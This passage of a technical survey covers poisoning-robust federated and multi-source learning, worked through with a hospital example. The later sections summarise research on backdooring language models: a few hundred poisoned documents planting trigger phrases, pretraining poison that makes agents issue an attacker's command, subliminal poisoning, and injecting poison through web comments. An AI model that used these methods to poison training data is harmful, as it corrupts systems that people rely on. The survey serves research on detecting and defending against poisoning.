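| No attack | 0.533 | 0.540 |
| Label flipping | 0.528 | 0.500 |
| Attack designed for Krum | 0.321 | 0.484 |
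| Attack designed for the trimmed mean | 0.326 | 0.517 |

The grouped version resists false updates much better but does slightly worse against label flipping. Rassou and Gonzalez attribute the weaker result to the small groups, because with only ten participants to compare, there is less room for error in the trust scores.

Some of the gain may come from more clean data. Each group had 100 root examples, so the grouped version used 1,000 in total, while FLTrust used only 100. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples among the ten groups in a test on handwritten digits, accuracy without an attack fell from 0.963 to 0.788. They didn't test FLTrust with 1,000 examples.

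The groups in this experiment were also unusually clear-cut. In a more realistic test, 30 participants held photographs from wildlife cameras in three African regions, with one group per region. An attack designed for the trimmed mean lowered FLTrust's accuracy from 0.638 to 0.430, but lowered the grouped version's only from 0.646 to 0.603. Plain averaging still did best, both with and without attacks. Photographs from the same region varied a lot with weather, light and camera position, so even a regional root dataset was a poor guide. None of the attacks in this test targeted averaging, so the result doesn't show that averaging is safe.

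### Outside auditors

A server operator may have no clean data, perhaps because privacy rules prevent it from collecting any. *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that another organisation hold the root dataset and check the updates. In the hospital example, that organisation could be a professional association of radiologists.

In each round, the auditor trains the current model on the root dataset and compares the result with the participants' updates, which the server forwards. The auditor returns a score for each participant, which the server uses as a weight. The auditor compares only the parameters that matter most to the model, because distances between very long vectors tend to be almost equal, which makes it hard to tell who is honest.

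The arrangement requires an honest auditor, but not an honest majority of participants. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable because an auditor has legal obligations and a reputation to protect. But a hacked auditor could give the highest scores to corrupted hospitals, and the server would have no data of its own with which to detect this.

A second organisation also sees every hospital's individual updates, which can reveal private information. Perifanis and Pavlidis used a single participant's update to recover the labels of all five private images in a batch, although their reconstructions of the images were poor.

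## When honest sources differ

The guarantee that Konstantinov and colleagues proved for the agreement filter assumes that all honest sources draw from the same distribution. When they don't, the filter can reject honest hospitals.

Suppose all ten hospitals are honest and label their scans correctly. Children make up 5% of scans at six of them and 30% at the other four, and tumours look different in children. A model that reads adults' scans correctly and gets every child's scan wrong has an error rate of 5% at the six hospitals and 30% at the four. If H contains such a model, the discrepancy between the two groups is at least about 0.25, above the threshold of 0.165. Each of the six has five neighbours and passes, but the filter rejects the other four because each has only three.

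The learner loses 4,000 correctly labelled scans, including 1,200 of the 1,500 that show children. This happens even if some model in H is perfect at all ten hospitals, because the discrepancy also depends on models nobody would choose. Most of the harm falls on children. A model that misreads half of their scans has an error rate of 2.5% on the accepted data but 15% at the rejected hospitals.

FLEA would keep the same six hospitals. It allows for honest differences of order η, but the differences here are much larger. A root dataset collected at one of the six would also disadvantage the other four.

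Raising the threshold to 0.35 would let the four hospitals in, but it would also admit poisoned data that differs by as much as theirs. Suppose an attacker controls two of the six, and a certain tumour appears in 5% of scans everywhere. At each of his hospitals he replaces 250 scans, including all correct examples of this tumour, with images of it labelled "healthy". His data is about 0.25 away from that of the four honest hospitals with similar patients, so it passes. The pool contains 500 false examples of the tumour and 400 correct ones, and the model with the lowest empirical risk misses it. The original threshold would limit him to about 330 false examples, but it would also reject the four hospitals with more children. That would leave only 200 correct examples, so the attack would still succeed.

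### Losing rare cases without any attack

Rules for combining updates in federated learning have the same weakness if they are designed to find a typical participant. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give an example in which about half the participants hold the value 1 and the rest hold −1. The average is close to 0, but Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all return 1 or −1.

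They also trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 honest participants who held different digits, some much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%, which corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits.

An attacker can make this worse by having all the participants he controls copy one honest participant's updates, similar to the copying attack Tian and colleagues used against scoring rules. With 5 of 25 participants copying, accuracy was 37.3% with Krum and 64.3% with the coordinate-wise median, but 92.7% with plain averaging. When all participants had similar data, accuracy stayed above 90% with every rule under the same attack.

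### No single model for everyone

Sometimes no rule can help, even with unlimited data. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* considers sources that see different inputs but share one correct labelling rule. Suppose only hospitals 1 and 2 see a certain kind of scan, which hospital 1 always labels "tumour" and hospital 2 always labels "healthy". One of them is corrupted, but the other eight hospitals have no such scans, so their data can't show which one. A shared model has to give one answer, which may be wrong for every patient at the honest hospital.

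The average error over the nine honest hospitals is then only one in nine, because all the errors occur at one hospital. The impossibility result therefore concerns the goal of a shared model that works for every honest source, which is stricter than low average risk.

Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, prove a limit that applies to any learning procedure, whether or not the sources share a distribution. Take any bad outcome, such as a wrong diagnosis for one particular patient, that has probability q without an attack. An attacker who controls a fraction α of the sources can raise this probability to

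q^(1 − pα)

Here p measures how far the attacker can change the data of the sources he controls, with p = 1 for full control. For fixed q, the increase is at least proportional to pα. If he fully controls two of ten hospitals, a 5% chance of a wrong diagnosis rises to 9.1%.

The attack needs no false labels. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, explains how it works. Whenever a corrupted source has to submit an example, the attacker draws a genuine one and simulates the rest of the training. The attacker submits the example if the simulated model shows the bad outcome, and otherwise draws again.

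The earlier version also states that such an attacker can cut the probability of success by a factor of 1 − pα, whatever the procedure. This can't be true in general, because an attacker can't affect a learner that ignores the data and always returns the same good model.

The 2019 result is compatible with the agreement filter's guarantee. With enough data from a single distribution, q stays tiny even under attack, rising, for example, from one in a million to about one in 63,000. The attack matters more when only a few hospitals treat a certain group of patients, because the model may then have a substantial chance of failing that group even without an attacker.

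### The error floor

When all honest sources share a distribution, the error from corruption disappears as each source gets more samples. When their distributions differ, part of the error remains. Suppose a model is a single number w, and hospital i has the loss ½(w − aᵢ)², so its ideal model is aᵢ. Eight hospitals report aᵢ = 0 and two report aᵢ = 1.

If the two hospitals reporting aᵢ = 1 are corrupted, the best model for the honest hospitals is w = 0. If instead those two are honest and two of the other eight are corrupted, six honest hospitals have aᵢ = 0 and two have aᵢ = 1, so the best model is their average, w = 0.25. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so whatever w it chooses is off by at least 0.125 in one of them. More scans or longer training would not lower this minimum.

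Let ζ² be the average squared distance between the honest participants' gradients and their mean. It is 0.1875 in the second case. For a general α, the same argument shows that the squared gradient of the average honest loss can't be guaranteed to fall below

α / (4(1 − 2α)) · ζ²

which is ζ²/12 for α = 0.2. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a floor of order αζ² for every optimisation algorithm. For losses with curvature of at least μ, the excess loss also has a floor, of order αζ²/μ. In both results, an honest participant with unusual data looks just like an attacker.

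*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a test for aggregation rules. A rule has robustness coefficient κ if the squared distance between its output and the honest average never exceeds κ times the variance of the honest updates. No rule can have κ below α/(1 − 2α). The example shows why. In the first case, the eight honest values are identical, so their variance is 0 and the rule must return exactly 0. In the second case, 0 misses the honest average by 0.25, and the square of that is a third of the variance, so κ must be at least 1/3.

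With such a rule, gradient descent reduces the squared gradient to at most 4κζ², plus a term that shrinks with the number of rounds. For Krum and the two medians, κ does not go to zero as α does. Their error therefore stays of order ζ² even when nobody attacks, which is consistent with the classifiers' failure to learn the rare digits. The trimmed mean does better because its κ is of order α when α is small.

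Karimireddy and colleagues also show that the floor can be avoided if the honest gradients become more alike as training approaches the optimum, which leaves an attacker less and less variation to hide in. The honest gradients' average squared distance from their mean must be at most B² times the squared length of that mean, with B² < 1/(60cα), where c depends on the aggregation rule. This requires every honest participant's gradient to be zero at the optimum, as happens when a model has enough parameters to fit all their data perfectly.

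The limit on B is strict, though. With α = 0.2 and c = 1, it requires honest gradients to typically differ from their mean by no more than 29% of the mean's length. No model fits both labels when two honest hospitals label the same scan differently.

### Averaging updates before combining them

Without that extra condition, a server can still try to reach the floor. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. Groups of size b reduce the variance by a factor of b, but one corrupted update corrupts its whole group's average, so the corrupted share can also grow by a factor of b.

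If two of ten hospitals are corrupted, the server can group the hospitals into five random pairs and average each pair. The corrupted hospitals land in different pairs eight times out of nine, which makes two of the five averages bad but still leaves an honest majority. Groups of three would give only four averages, and two bad ones would be half of them.

The table gives percentage accuracy in the two experiments on digits, where participants held different digits. Centred clipping limits how far each update can be from an initial guess of the average, then averages the results.

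| Rule | No attack | No attack, pairs | Copying attack | Copying attack, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Pairing restores most of the lost accuracy for the geometric median but not for Krum. Centred clipping works almost as well without pairing, but the server has to choose the clipping limit, and the right choice depends on how much the honest updates vary.

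Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing depends on a favourable random division into groups, so its guarantee holds only on average. Their alternative, nearest neighbour mixing, involves no randomness. If the server expects at most f of the N participants to be corrupted, it replaces each update with the average of the N − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule.

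Suppose five honest hospitals send 0, three honest ones send 1, and two corrupted hospitals copy the majority by sending 0. The honest average is 0.375, but the median of the ten updates is 0. Mixing replaces each 0 with the average of seven 0s and one 1, which is 0.125, and each 1 with 0.375. The median is now 0.125, so the three hospitals that sent 1 have some influence again. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing reduces κ to order α for the standard rules, which matches the floor for any α below one half.

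Both methods are designed to minimize the average loss across honest sources, so a model can be close to optimal on that measure and still perform badly for a hospital whose data differ from the others'.

### A model for each source

If each source can have its own model, the dispute between hospitals 1 and 2 has a simple solution. Each gets a model that agrees with its own labels, so whichever is honest gets a correct one. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* gives an algorithm that does this without making every source learn from scratch:

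1. Find a model that fits all the data from at least nine tenths of the remaining sources.
2. Test it on fresh samples from each remaining source, and give it to those where it works.
3. Repeat with the rest. Once corrupted sources could make up more than a tenth of them, train a separate model for each.

Separate training for N sources takes N times as much data as learning one model. This algorithm takes on the order of αN + ln N times as much, provided N is at most on the order of the VC dimension. For 1,000 sources of which 1% are corrupted, the factor is about 17 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. But the algorithm's first step tries groups of sources, and the number of groups grows exponentially. The paper conjectures that no fast algorithm can do much better than separate training.

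The algorithm would not help ten hospitals if two were corrupted. More than a tenth of them would be corrupted, so it would go straight to separate training.

Tian and colleagues study a setting in which the sources may also disagree about labels. Source i has its own best model wᵢ*, and w* minimises the average risk over all sources, counting what the corrupted ones would have supplied without the attack. Let ζ now be the heterogeneity over all N sources, and let ζᵢ limit the distance between source i's gradient and the average gradient. No method can guarantee an error in w* below the order of

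√(d/(Nm)) + α/√m + √α · ζ

The last term is the earlier floor without the square. An attacker can reach it by erasing the data of the most unusual sources. If a fraction α of the sources are at distance c from the rest, erasing their data moves the average by αc, and ζ is about √α · c.

For the personal model wᵢ*, the lower bound is of order

min{ √(d/(Nm)) + α/√m + √α · ζ + ζᵢ , √(d/m) }

The second option, √(d/m), is the error from training alone. For ten hospitals with 1,000 scans each, two of them corrupted, and a model with 100 parameters, this error is 0.32. The first two terms of the other option add up to 0.11. Therefore, if ζᵢ = ζ, collaboration can help a hospital as long as ζ is below about 0.15, ignoring constants and logarithms.

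### Filtering by direction

Tian and colleagues also give an efficient method that reaches these bounds up to logarithmic factors if m is at least of order d, and in some other cases. In each round, the server combines the sources' gradients into a robust average g and uses it to update the shared model. To update its personal model, each source compares its own gradient with g. If the difference is shorter than a limit λ, the source uses g, so ordinary sources follow the group. If it is longer, the source shortens the difference by λ and adds the rest to g, so unusual sources mostly follow their own data.

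The robust average comes from a filter that treats each source's gradient as one point:

1. Estimate how much honest gradients should vary in each direction.
2. Find the direction in which the actual gradients exceed this variance the most.
3. If the excess is small, return the average of the remaining gradients.
4. Otherwise, take the fraction α of sources that deviate most in that direction, remove one of them at random with a probability proportional to its squared deviation, and go back to step 2.

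The filter can catch the copying attack that defeats rules that score sources individually. In the earlier example with d = 1,000, 200 of the 1,000 sources submit the same honest data. An honest source's mean is typically √(d/m) from the centre, but this distance is spread over 1,000 directions, with a variance of 1/m in each. The 200 copies all deviate in the same direction and raise the variance there by about 160/m. By chance alone, the largest measured variance would be only about 4/m or 5/m.

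To stay hidden, the attacker must keep the extra variance small in every direction. If the attacker's sources all shift by b in one direction, they add about αb² to the variance and move the average by αb. When honest sources share a distribution, the filter tolerates an excess variance of order α/m, apart from sampling noise and logarithms. So b can be at most of order 1/√m, and the average moves by at most order α/√m, a bound that does not include the dimension d.

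When honest sources differ, the filter must also tolerate an excess of order ζ², because their differences could all lie in one direction. Then b can be as large as ζ/√α, and the attacker can move the average by √α · ζ, which matches the lower bound.

The filter's first step needs its own trusted subset. Each source's samples give an estimate of how much its gradient varies by chance. The server compares these estimates in pairs and averages those that are close to at least a quarter of the others.

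The guarantee requires a loss that is smooth and strongly convex near each source's best model, gradients with few extreme values, a starting point close to the solution, and a known α. Deep networks generally don't meet these conditions. The covariance matrix also becomes too large, with 10¹² entries for a model with a million parameters. Karimireddy and colleagues considered earlier methods of this type infeasible at large scale because the running time of those methods grows at least quadratically with the number of parameters.

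Tian and colleagues tested the method on simulated linear regression with 50 parameters and 40 sources, a fifth of them corrupted. Each source had 50 samples. The table shows the average distance between an honest source's estimated coefficients and its true ones. The columns differ in how far the true coefficients typically are from the common centre.

| Method | Distance 0 | Distance 1.4 | Distance 2.8 |
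|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 1.87 | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| Shared model, plain average | 13.06 | 13.14 | 13.35 |
| Shared model, coordinate-wise median | 0.41 | 1.65 | 3.21 |
| Shared model, filter on group averages | 0.21 | 1.44 | 2.85 |
| Personal models pulled towards a centre | 0.39 | 1.32 | 1.90 |
| Personal models, Tian and colleagues | 0.22 | 1.08 | 1.62 |

In the last column of the table, even the best shared model is worse for an honest source than training alone, while the new method is still better than training alone. However, the corruption was crude. The corrupted sources had shifted inputs, their coefficients were three times as large with the opposite sign, and none was designed to evade the filter.

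The researchers also used smartphone data from 30 volunteers to recognise when a person was sitting, treating each volunteer as a source. With a quarter of the volunteers corrupted, the method's error was 2.3%, compared with 5.9% for training alone and 5.0% for the coordinate-wise median. Without corruption, a simple method that pulls all models towards their mean was slightly better, at 1.9% against 2.1%, but its error rose to 3.3% when only 5% of the volunteers were corrupted.

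### Keeping sources separate in training

All these methods compute one gradient per source. A learner could also pool the samples and apply a robust rule to the gradients of individual samples. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, shows how badly this can fail. For linear and logistic regression with the geometric median or a clipped average, an attacker can make any model he likes a resting point of the training if

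d ≥ 169 · (honest samples / poisoned samples)²

About 1.7 million parameters are enough when 1% of the data is poisoned, and about 2,700 are enough when 20% is. The theorem assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction and that there are very many of them, over 100 million in the 20% case.

In high dimensions, the gradient of a single honest sample is almost at right angles to the direction in which the model should move, so each sample contributes little. An attacker who can choose both inputs and labels can make each poisoned sample up to about √d times as effective as an honest one.

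Keeping the sources separate limits a hostile source to one vote, even if it submits a million samples, so security depends on the share of hostile sources and not on how much data they send. It also makes each honest source's gradient more informative, because the gradient averages over many samples. Hoang conjectures that, with m samples per source, the number of parameters at which the attack works rises by a factor of m, up to logarithms, and that the ratio counts sources instead of samples. The proof for single samples does not carry over directly, so the conjecture remains open.

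The argument assumes that honest sources label their data by the same rule. Hoang points out that they often don't in language models and recommendation systems, and cites Farhadkhani and colleagues' proof that such disagreement makes a system more vulnerable. If two groups of users disagree about whether a post is offensive, collecting more data from each user gives a more precise measure of the disagreement but doesn't change ζ, so the floor of order αζ² stays the same.

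## Poison and fake sources that comparison misses

The agreement filter's guarantee limits a model's average error and treats every dataset as coming from a separate party. An attacker can exploit both features without submitting anything that looks unusual.

### How little a few false points change

If an attacker changes a fraction p of a source's m points, a model's number of errors changes by at most pm, because each changed point adds or removes at most one error. The model's 0/1 empirical risk is its number of errors divided by m, so the risk changes by at most p. This is true of every model in H, so the discrepancy between the original and altered datasets is at most p, whatever the attacker puts in those points.

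An earlier example used this bound for two hospitals with 40 false scans each. With 50 false scans each (p = 5%), Hoeffding's inequality still gives a probability of more than 98% that both hospitals pass the filter's threshold of 0.165.

The pool then contains 100 false scans among 10,000, so no model's pooled risk changes by more than 0.01, and the theorem still holds. But suppose the false scans all show tumours, carry a small patch in one corner and are labelled "healthy". Let h* be the best model in H, and suppose H also contains a model h′ that predicts "healthy" for any scan with the patch and otherwise matches h*. Real patients' scans have no patch, so the two models have the same true risk. On the pooled data, h′ makes up to 100 fewer errors because it matches all the false labels.

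A learner that minimises empirical risk therefore selects h′ over h*. The excess risk of h′ is zero, yet it misses every tumour that the attacker marks with the patch.

### Errors on a chosen patient

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who knows which patient the model will diagnose next. The attacker sees a single pool of n training samples and can replace up to a fraction p of them. The error is the probability that the attacker can get a randomly chosen patient misdiagnosed. The attack can differ for each patient, so no single model has to make all these errors.

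They prove that if some model in H is perfect, the lowest achievable error is of order vp, where v is the VC dimension. A simple attack shows why it can't be much lower. Suppose one type of scan is common and v − 1 types are rare, each making up slightly less than a fraction p of all scans, and H allows any combination of answers. If the attacker knows that the next patient has a scan of a rare type, he can replace every training example of that type. The learner then has to guess and is wrong half the time. The rare types together account for about (v − 1)p of all patients, so the error is about (v − 1)p/2.

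With v = 100 and p = 1%, this attack gives an error of nearly 50%. Yet plain empirical risk minimisation, given enough data, keeps the average error of any one poisoned model at 2% or less, as an earlier section explained. The targeted error can be much higher because the attacker can concentrate all his false samples on a single type of scan instead of spreading them over all patients.

Hanneke and colleagues reach the optimal order by splitting the data into about 7pn parts, training a model on each and taking a majority vote. The attacker changes at most pn samples, so he affects at most a seventh of the models. To swing the vote, he needs at least another 5/14 of the models to be wrong without his help. Each part has about 1/(7p) samples, so a typical model has an error of order vp, and that many models can be wrong at once only for a share of patients of the same order. With 10,000 scans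 and p = 1%, this means training 700 models on about 14 scans each, which is far too few for a neural network.

### Why the learner needs randomness

The situation is worse when no model is perfect. Suppose all scans look alike, but half the patients have a tumour. Any fixed answer is wrong for half of them. Suppose also that the learner predicts whichever diagnosis is more common among 10,000 training labels. About 5,000 of those labels will be tumours, with a standard deviation of 50, so an attacker who can change 150 labels can almost always choose which diagnosis is in the majority. If he knows the next patient's true diagnosis, he can choose the opposite one, and the learner will be wrong 99.9% of the time.

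Other deterministic rules have the same weakness. A rule that learns anything has to switch from "healthy" to "tumour" at some tumour rate, and near that rate its answer depends on chance. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic learner, there are cases where changing about √n of the n training samples, up to logarithmic factors, raises the learner's error to at least twice that of the best model. The share of samples the attacker has to change therefore shrinks as the dataset grows.

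Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) show in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that a randomised learner avoids this. In the example, where p is 1.5%, the learner can draw 1/p scans at random, or about 67, and follow the majority of their labels. On average, only one of the 67 has a changed label. One label can change the result only if the vote is almost tied, which happens with a probability of order 1/√67, or about 12%. The attacker's gain therefore falls from 50 percentage points to order √p.

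For a general class, they choose a model at random with probability proportional to exp(−λR̂(h)), so models with low empirical risk are more likely. By the bound at the start of this section, changing a fraction p of the samples changes each R̂(h) by at most p, so no model's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2λp). A small λ makes the choice harder to influence but also makes poor models more likely. The best λ gives an excess error of order √(p · ln|H|) plus the usual sampling error. For infinite classes, the optimal rate is √(vp), up to logarithmic factors.

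The constants in the proven bound are large. With 1,000 models and 10,000 scans, the bound is 0.24 if the attacker changes one scan and above 1 if he changes 100.

The learner doesn't have to keep its random choices secret. It can draw one number r between 0 and 1 and answer "tumour" if r is below the probability that a randomly chosen model would give that answer. False data then changes the answer only if r lies between the probabilities before and after the attack. An attacker who knows r can work out whether he will succeed, but knowing it doesn't widen the gap between the two probabilities.

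For a fixed p, neither of these rates improves with more data, and both grow with the complexity of the class. A defence with good average accuracy can therefore leave a patient the attacker targets very vulnerable, especially if the model is complex.

The theorems do assume a stronger attacker, one who can overwrite any sample in the pool. An attacker who controls only two of the ten hospitals can't erase the examples at the other eight, but he can still outnumber them wherever honest data is scarce, as with the tumours from the rare machine in an earlier section.

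### Backdoors in trained networks

A backdoor in a real network could still be visible as a small loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates this loss exactly for a small model with two classes of Gaussian data. The attacker adds a trigger to a fraction p of one class and gives those samples the other label. Accuracy on clean data changes only by order p², so halving the fraction of poisoned samples reduces the change to about a quarter.

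*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a general reason why damage grows with the square of the poison rate p. If the loss is smooth, a little poison moves the learned parameters by an amount proportional to p. The risk is flat at the best model, so a small step away raises it only in proportion to the square of the step. Language models did not follow this rule exactly. In the paper's training runs with random corruption, the damage grew as a power of p that was not a whole number and that changed with model size and training time. These runs measured general quality and did not include a backdoor.

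An attacker who uses less poison needs a stronger trigger. In Seddik and Seddik's analysis, cutting the poison by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong if the model is linear, but only about three times as strong if the model learns its own features. Networks that learned their features also needed weaker triggers in experiments on three standard image collections. The filters in earlier sections usually compared sources with linear classifiers, even when the final model was more flexible, so a trigger may be too faint for the linear comparison to detect and still strong enough to mislead the network.

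Comparing updates in federated learning has a similar weakness. An update computed mostly from clean data points mostly in the right direction, so it can get a high trust score and still carry a backdoor. In the earlier test with sketches, FLTrust greatly reduced a backdoor's success rate, but not to zero.

### Language models and a few hundred documents

Language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more of it. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters,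 and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models on poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data.

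A likely reason, which also made h′ attractive in the hospital example, is that the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so no amount of clean text contradicts what the model learns from them. Comparing average losses cannot realistically detect poisoning at this scale, since changing 0.00016% of the points changes a 0/1 risk by at most 0.0000016.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic versions of the further training that developers give a language model before releasing it. Continued training on clean text did slowly weaken one of the backdoors.

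Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the whole process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of a training text of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt containing the trigger and counted the prompts on which it issued the attacker's command at least once.

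| Model size | Prompts on which the attack worked |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

The type of trigger mattered a lot. The figures above are for triggers made of ordinary text that could turn up in a user's own files, while a rare string of symbols worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on them and the clean one 58.3%.

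A poison rate of 0.1% is 100 million tokens here, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. But Hu and colleagues still measured some success at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the earlier study.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend with model size. Its poison favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a rate of 0.1%, the poison shifted a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction tuning. A 65-million-parameter model kept 7.4 of 18.6 points. This poison had no trigger, so clean training may have corrected it more easily. The two studies also differ in their models, training and measures of success, so comparing them doesn't show whether larger models are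 more vulnerable.

### Poison that looks harmless alone

A learner might train a separate model on each source and reject any source whose model misbehaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show how this can fail. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. Another copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German.

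The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, it responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect. In a test with a fixed total of 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when all were.

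Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so either could explain the German, and training mostly links German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

The effect also occurs outside language models. Clarke and colleagues trained a small handwritten-digit classifier on 500 mislabelled images with a white patch, along with correctly labelled images of other digits. It misclassified 9.8% of those other digits when they carried the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images without a patch to the training data raised this error rate to 60.5%.

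For a group of hospitals, this means a source can pass inspection when checked alone, then become harmful when the learner adds honest data. The honest majority that the agreement filter relies on would then supply the contrast the backdoor depends on.

### One attacker, many sources

A limit on α, the share of corrupted sources, restrains an attacker only if adding each corrupted source takes effort, such as breaking into a hospital. If he can freely register fake sources, which security researchers call a Sybil attack, he chooses α himself. With eight honest hospitals and F fake ones, α is F/(8 + F). Four fake hospitals raise α to one third, where the agreement theorem no longer shows any benefit from sharing, and nine give the attacker a majority.

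Keeping each source's data separate, as Hoang recommends, stops an attacker from gaining influence by sending more data from one account, but gives them a stronger reason to open more accounts.

Websites are a particularly poor unit for counting sources. A learner that counts domain names would count one person's 1,000 sites as 1,000 independent publishers. An attacker can also write on other people's sites. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text in public comment sections would reach a training set by examining 181,857 web pages and simulating the rest of the process, without posting anything on real sites.

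They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the later filters. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13% that poison aimed at a random page ends up in the training data. This is small, but larger than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in the training collection they studied. The estimate rests on one set of filters, and some sites may block automated comments in ways that the saved pages don't show.

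In the theory of corrupted sources, a website with a single planted comment counts as corrupted. So α could exceed one half even if almost all the text on every site is genuine, and the agreement theorem would then give no guarantee. The pooled 0/1 risk would still change little, because it moves by no more than the false share of the pool, but a backdoor could succeed because it needs so few documents.

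### Checking identities and code

An organiser can easily check the identities of ten hospitals by requiring a medical licence and a signed contract. This excludes invented hospitals but not real ones that hackers control. For the open web, Graf and colleagues suggest that sites require users to log in before posting and limit how often they can post. Those who collect training data could remove comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can write, or look for text that appeared between two visits to a page. These measures also discard honest contributions, and they don't stop attackers who publish on their own sites or use stolen accounts.

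Trusted hardware can also monitor training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) present a system called Sentinel in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*. Sentinel installs a recorder in a protected part of the processor on each participant's device. During training, the recorder logs which steps the program takes and checks that the loaded data and settings such as the learning rate stay unchanged. It then signs a report that includes a fresh number from the server, so nobody can reuse an old report. The server accepts an update only if the report matches the expected program.

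Hardware checks stop a participant from inventing updates or altering data while the program runs. But a hospital that changes its labels before the program loads them still gets a valid report, because the code runs correctly on false data. Zhang and colleagues state that Sentinel doesn't directly defend against physical attacks, including tampering with sensors or inputs. Hardware checks can also make fake participants more expensive if each one needs its own device with its own key, but an attacker with enough money can buy the devices.

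A server can also give less weight to participants whose data or updates are too similar, on the grounds that one attacker's fake sources all push in the same direction. This catches exact copies, but the attacker can generate a separate set of false scans for each invented hospital. These sets will differ from one another about as much as honest ones do.

Penalising similarity also conflicts with the agreement filter, which accepts sources because they are similar. A strict penalty would hurt honest hospitals that treat similar patients, while a lenient one would miss fake sources with a little added noise.

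### One model per source

Instead of deciding which sources to trust, a learner can train a separate model on each one and let the models vote. A corrupted source then controls one vote, however cleverly the attacker designs its data. Hanneke and colleagues show that such a vote comes with a certificate, a number of changes that are guaranteed not to alter the answer. For each patient, it is

(votes for the winning answer − votes against it)/2 − 1

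They count changed samples, each of which can affect only one model. With one model per source, the same formula counts changed sources.

Suppose the ten hospitals' models vote 7 to 3 that a scan shows a tumour. The certificate is (7 − 3)/2 − 1 = 1. If one model in the majority changes its vote, the count becomes 6 to 4 and the answer stays the same, but a second change ties the vote at 5 to 5.

| Vote | Sources that can change without altering the answer |
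|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 4 |
| 9 to 1 | 3 |
| 8 to 2 | 2 |
| 7 to 3 | 1 |
| 6 to 4 | 0 |

If the attacker controls at most two hospitals, a vote of 8 to 2 or better would have had the same winner without the attack. A vote of 7 to 3 might not have, because both corrupted models may be among the seven.

Voting can stop the backdoor that the agreement filter missed. When a scan shows a tumour and has the patch in its corner, the models from the two compromised hospitals classify it as healthy. If the models from the eight honest hospitals detect the tumour, the vote gives the right diagnosis by 8 to 2. This defence doesn't require finding the false scans or knowing what the trigger looks like.

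The certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable. Ten honest models can all be wrong about the same scan, and the vote would then get the highest certificate in the table. Each model also learns from 1,000 scans instead of 10,000, so it makes more errors. Iofinova and colleagues found that a vote of this kind was less accurate and less fair than FLEA on all four datasets they tested. Honest models trained on few examples of a rare tumour will also disagree with each other, so an attacker needs only one or two votes to change the result.

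Fake sources can also defeat voting. The certificate covers only changes to existing sources, so an attacker who can register eleven new participants can overturn even a vote of 10 to 0.

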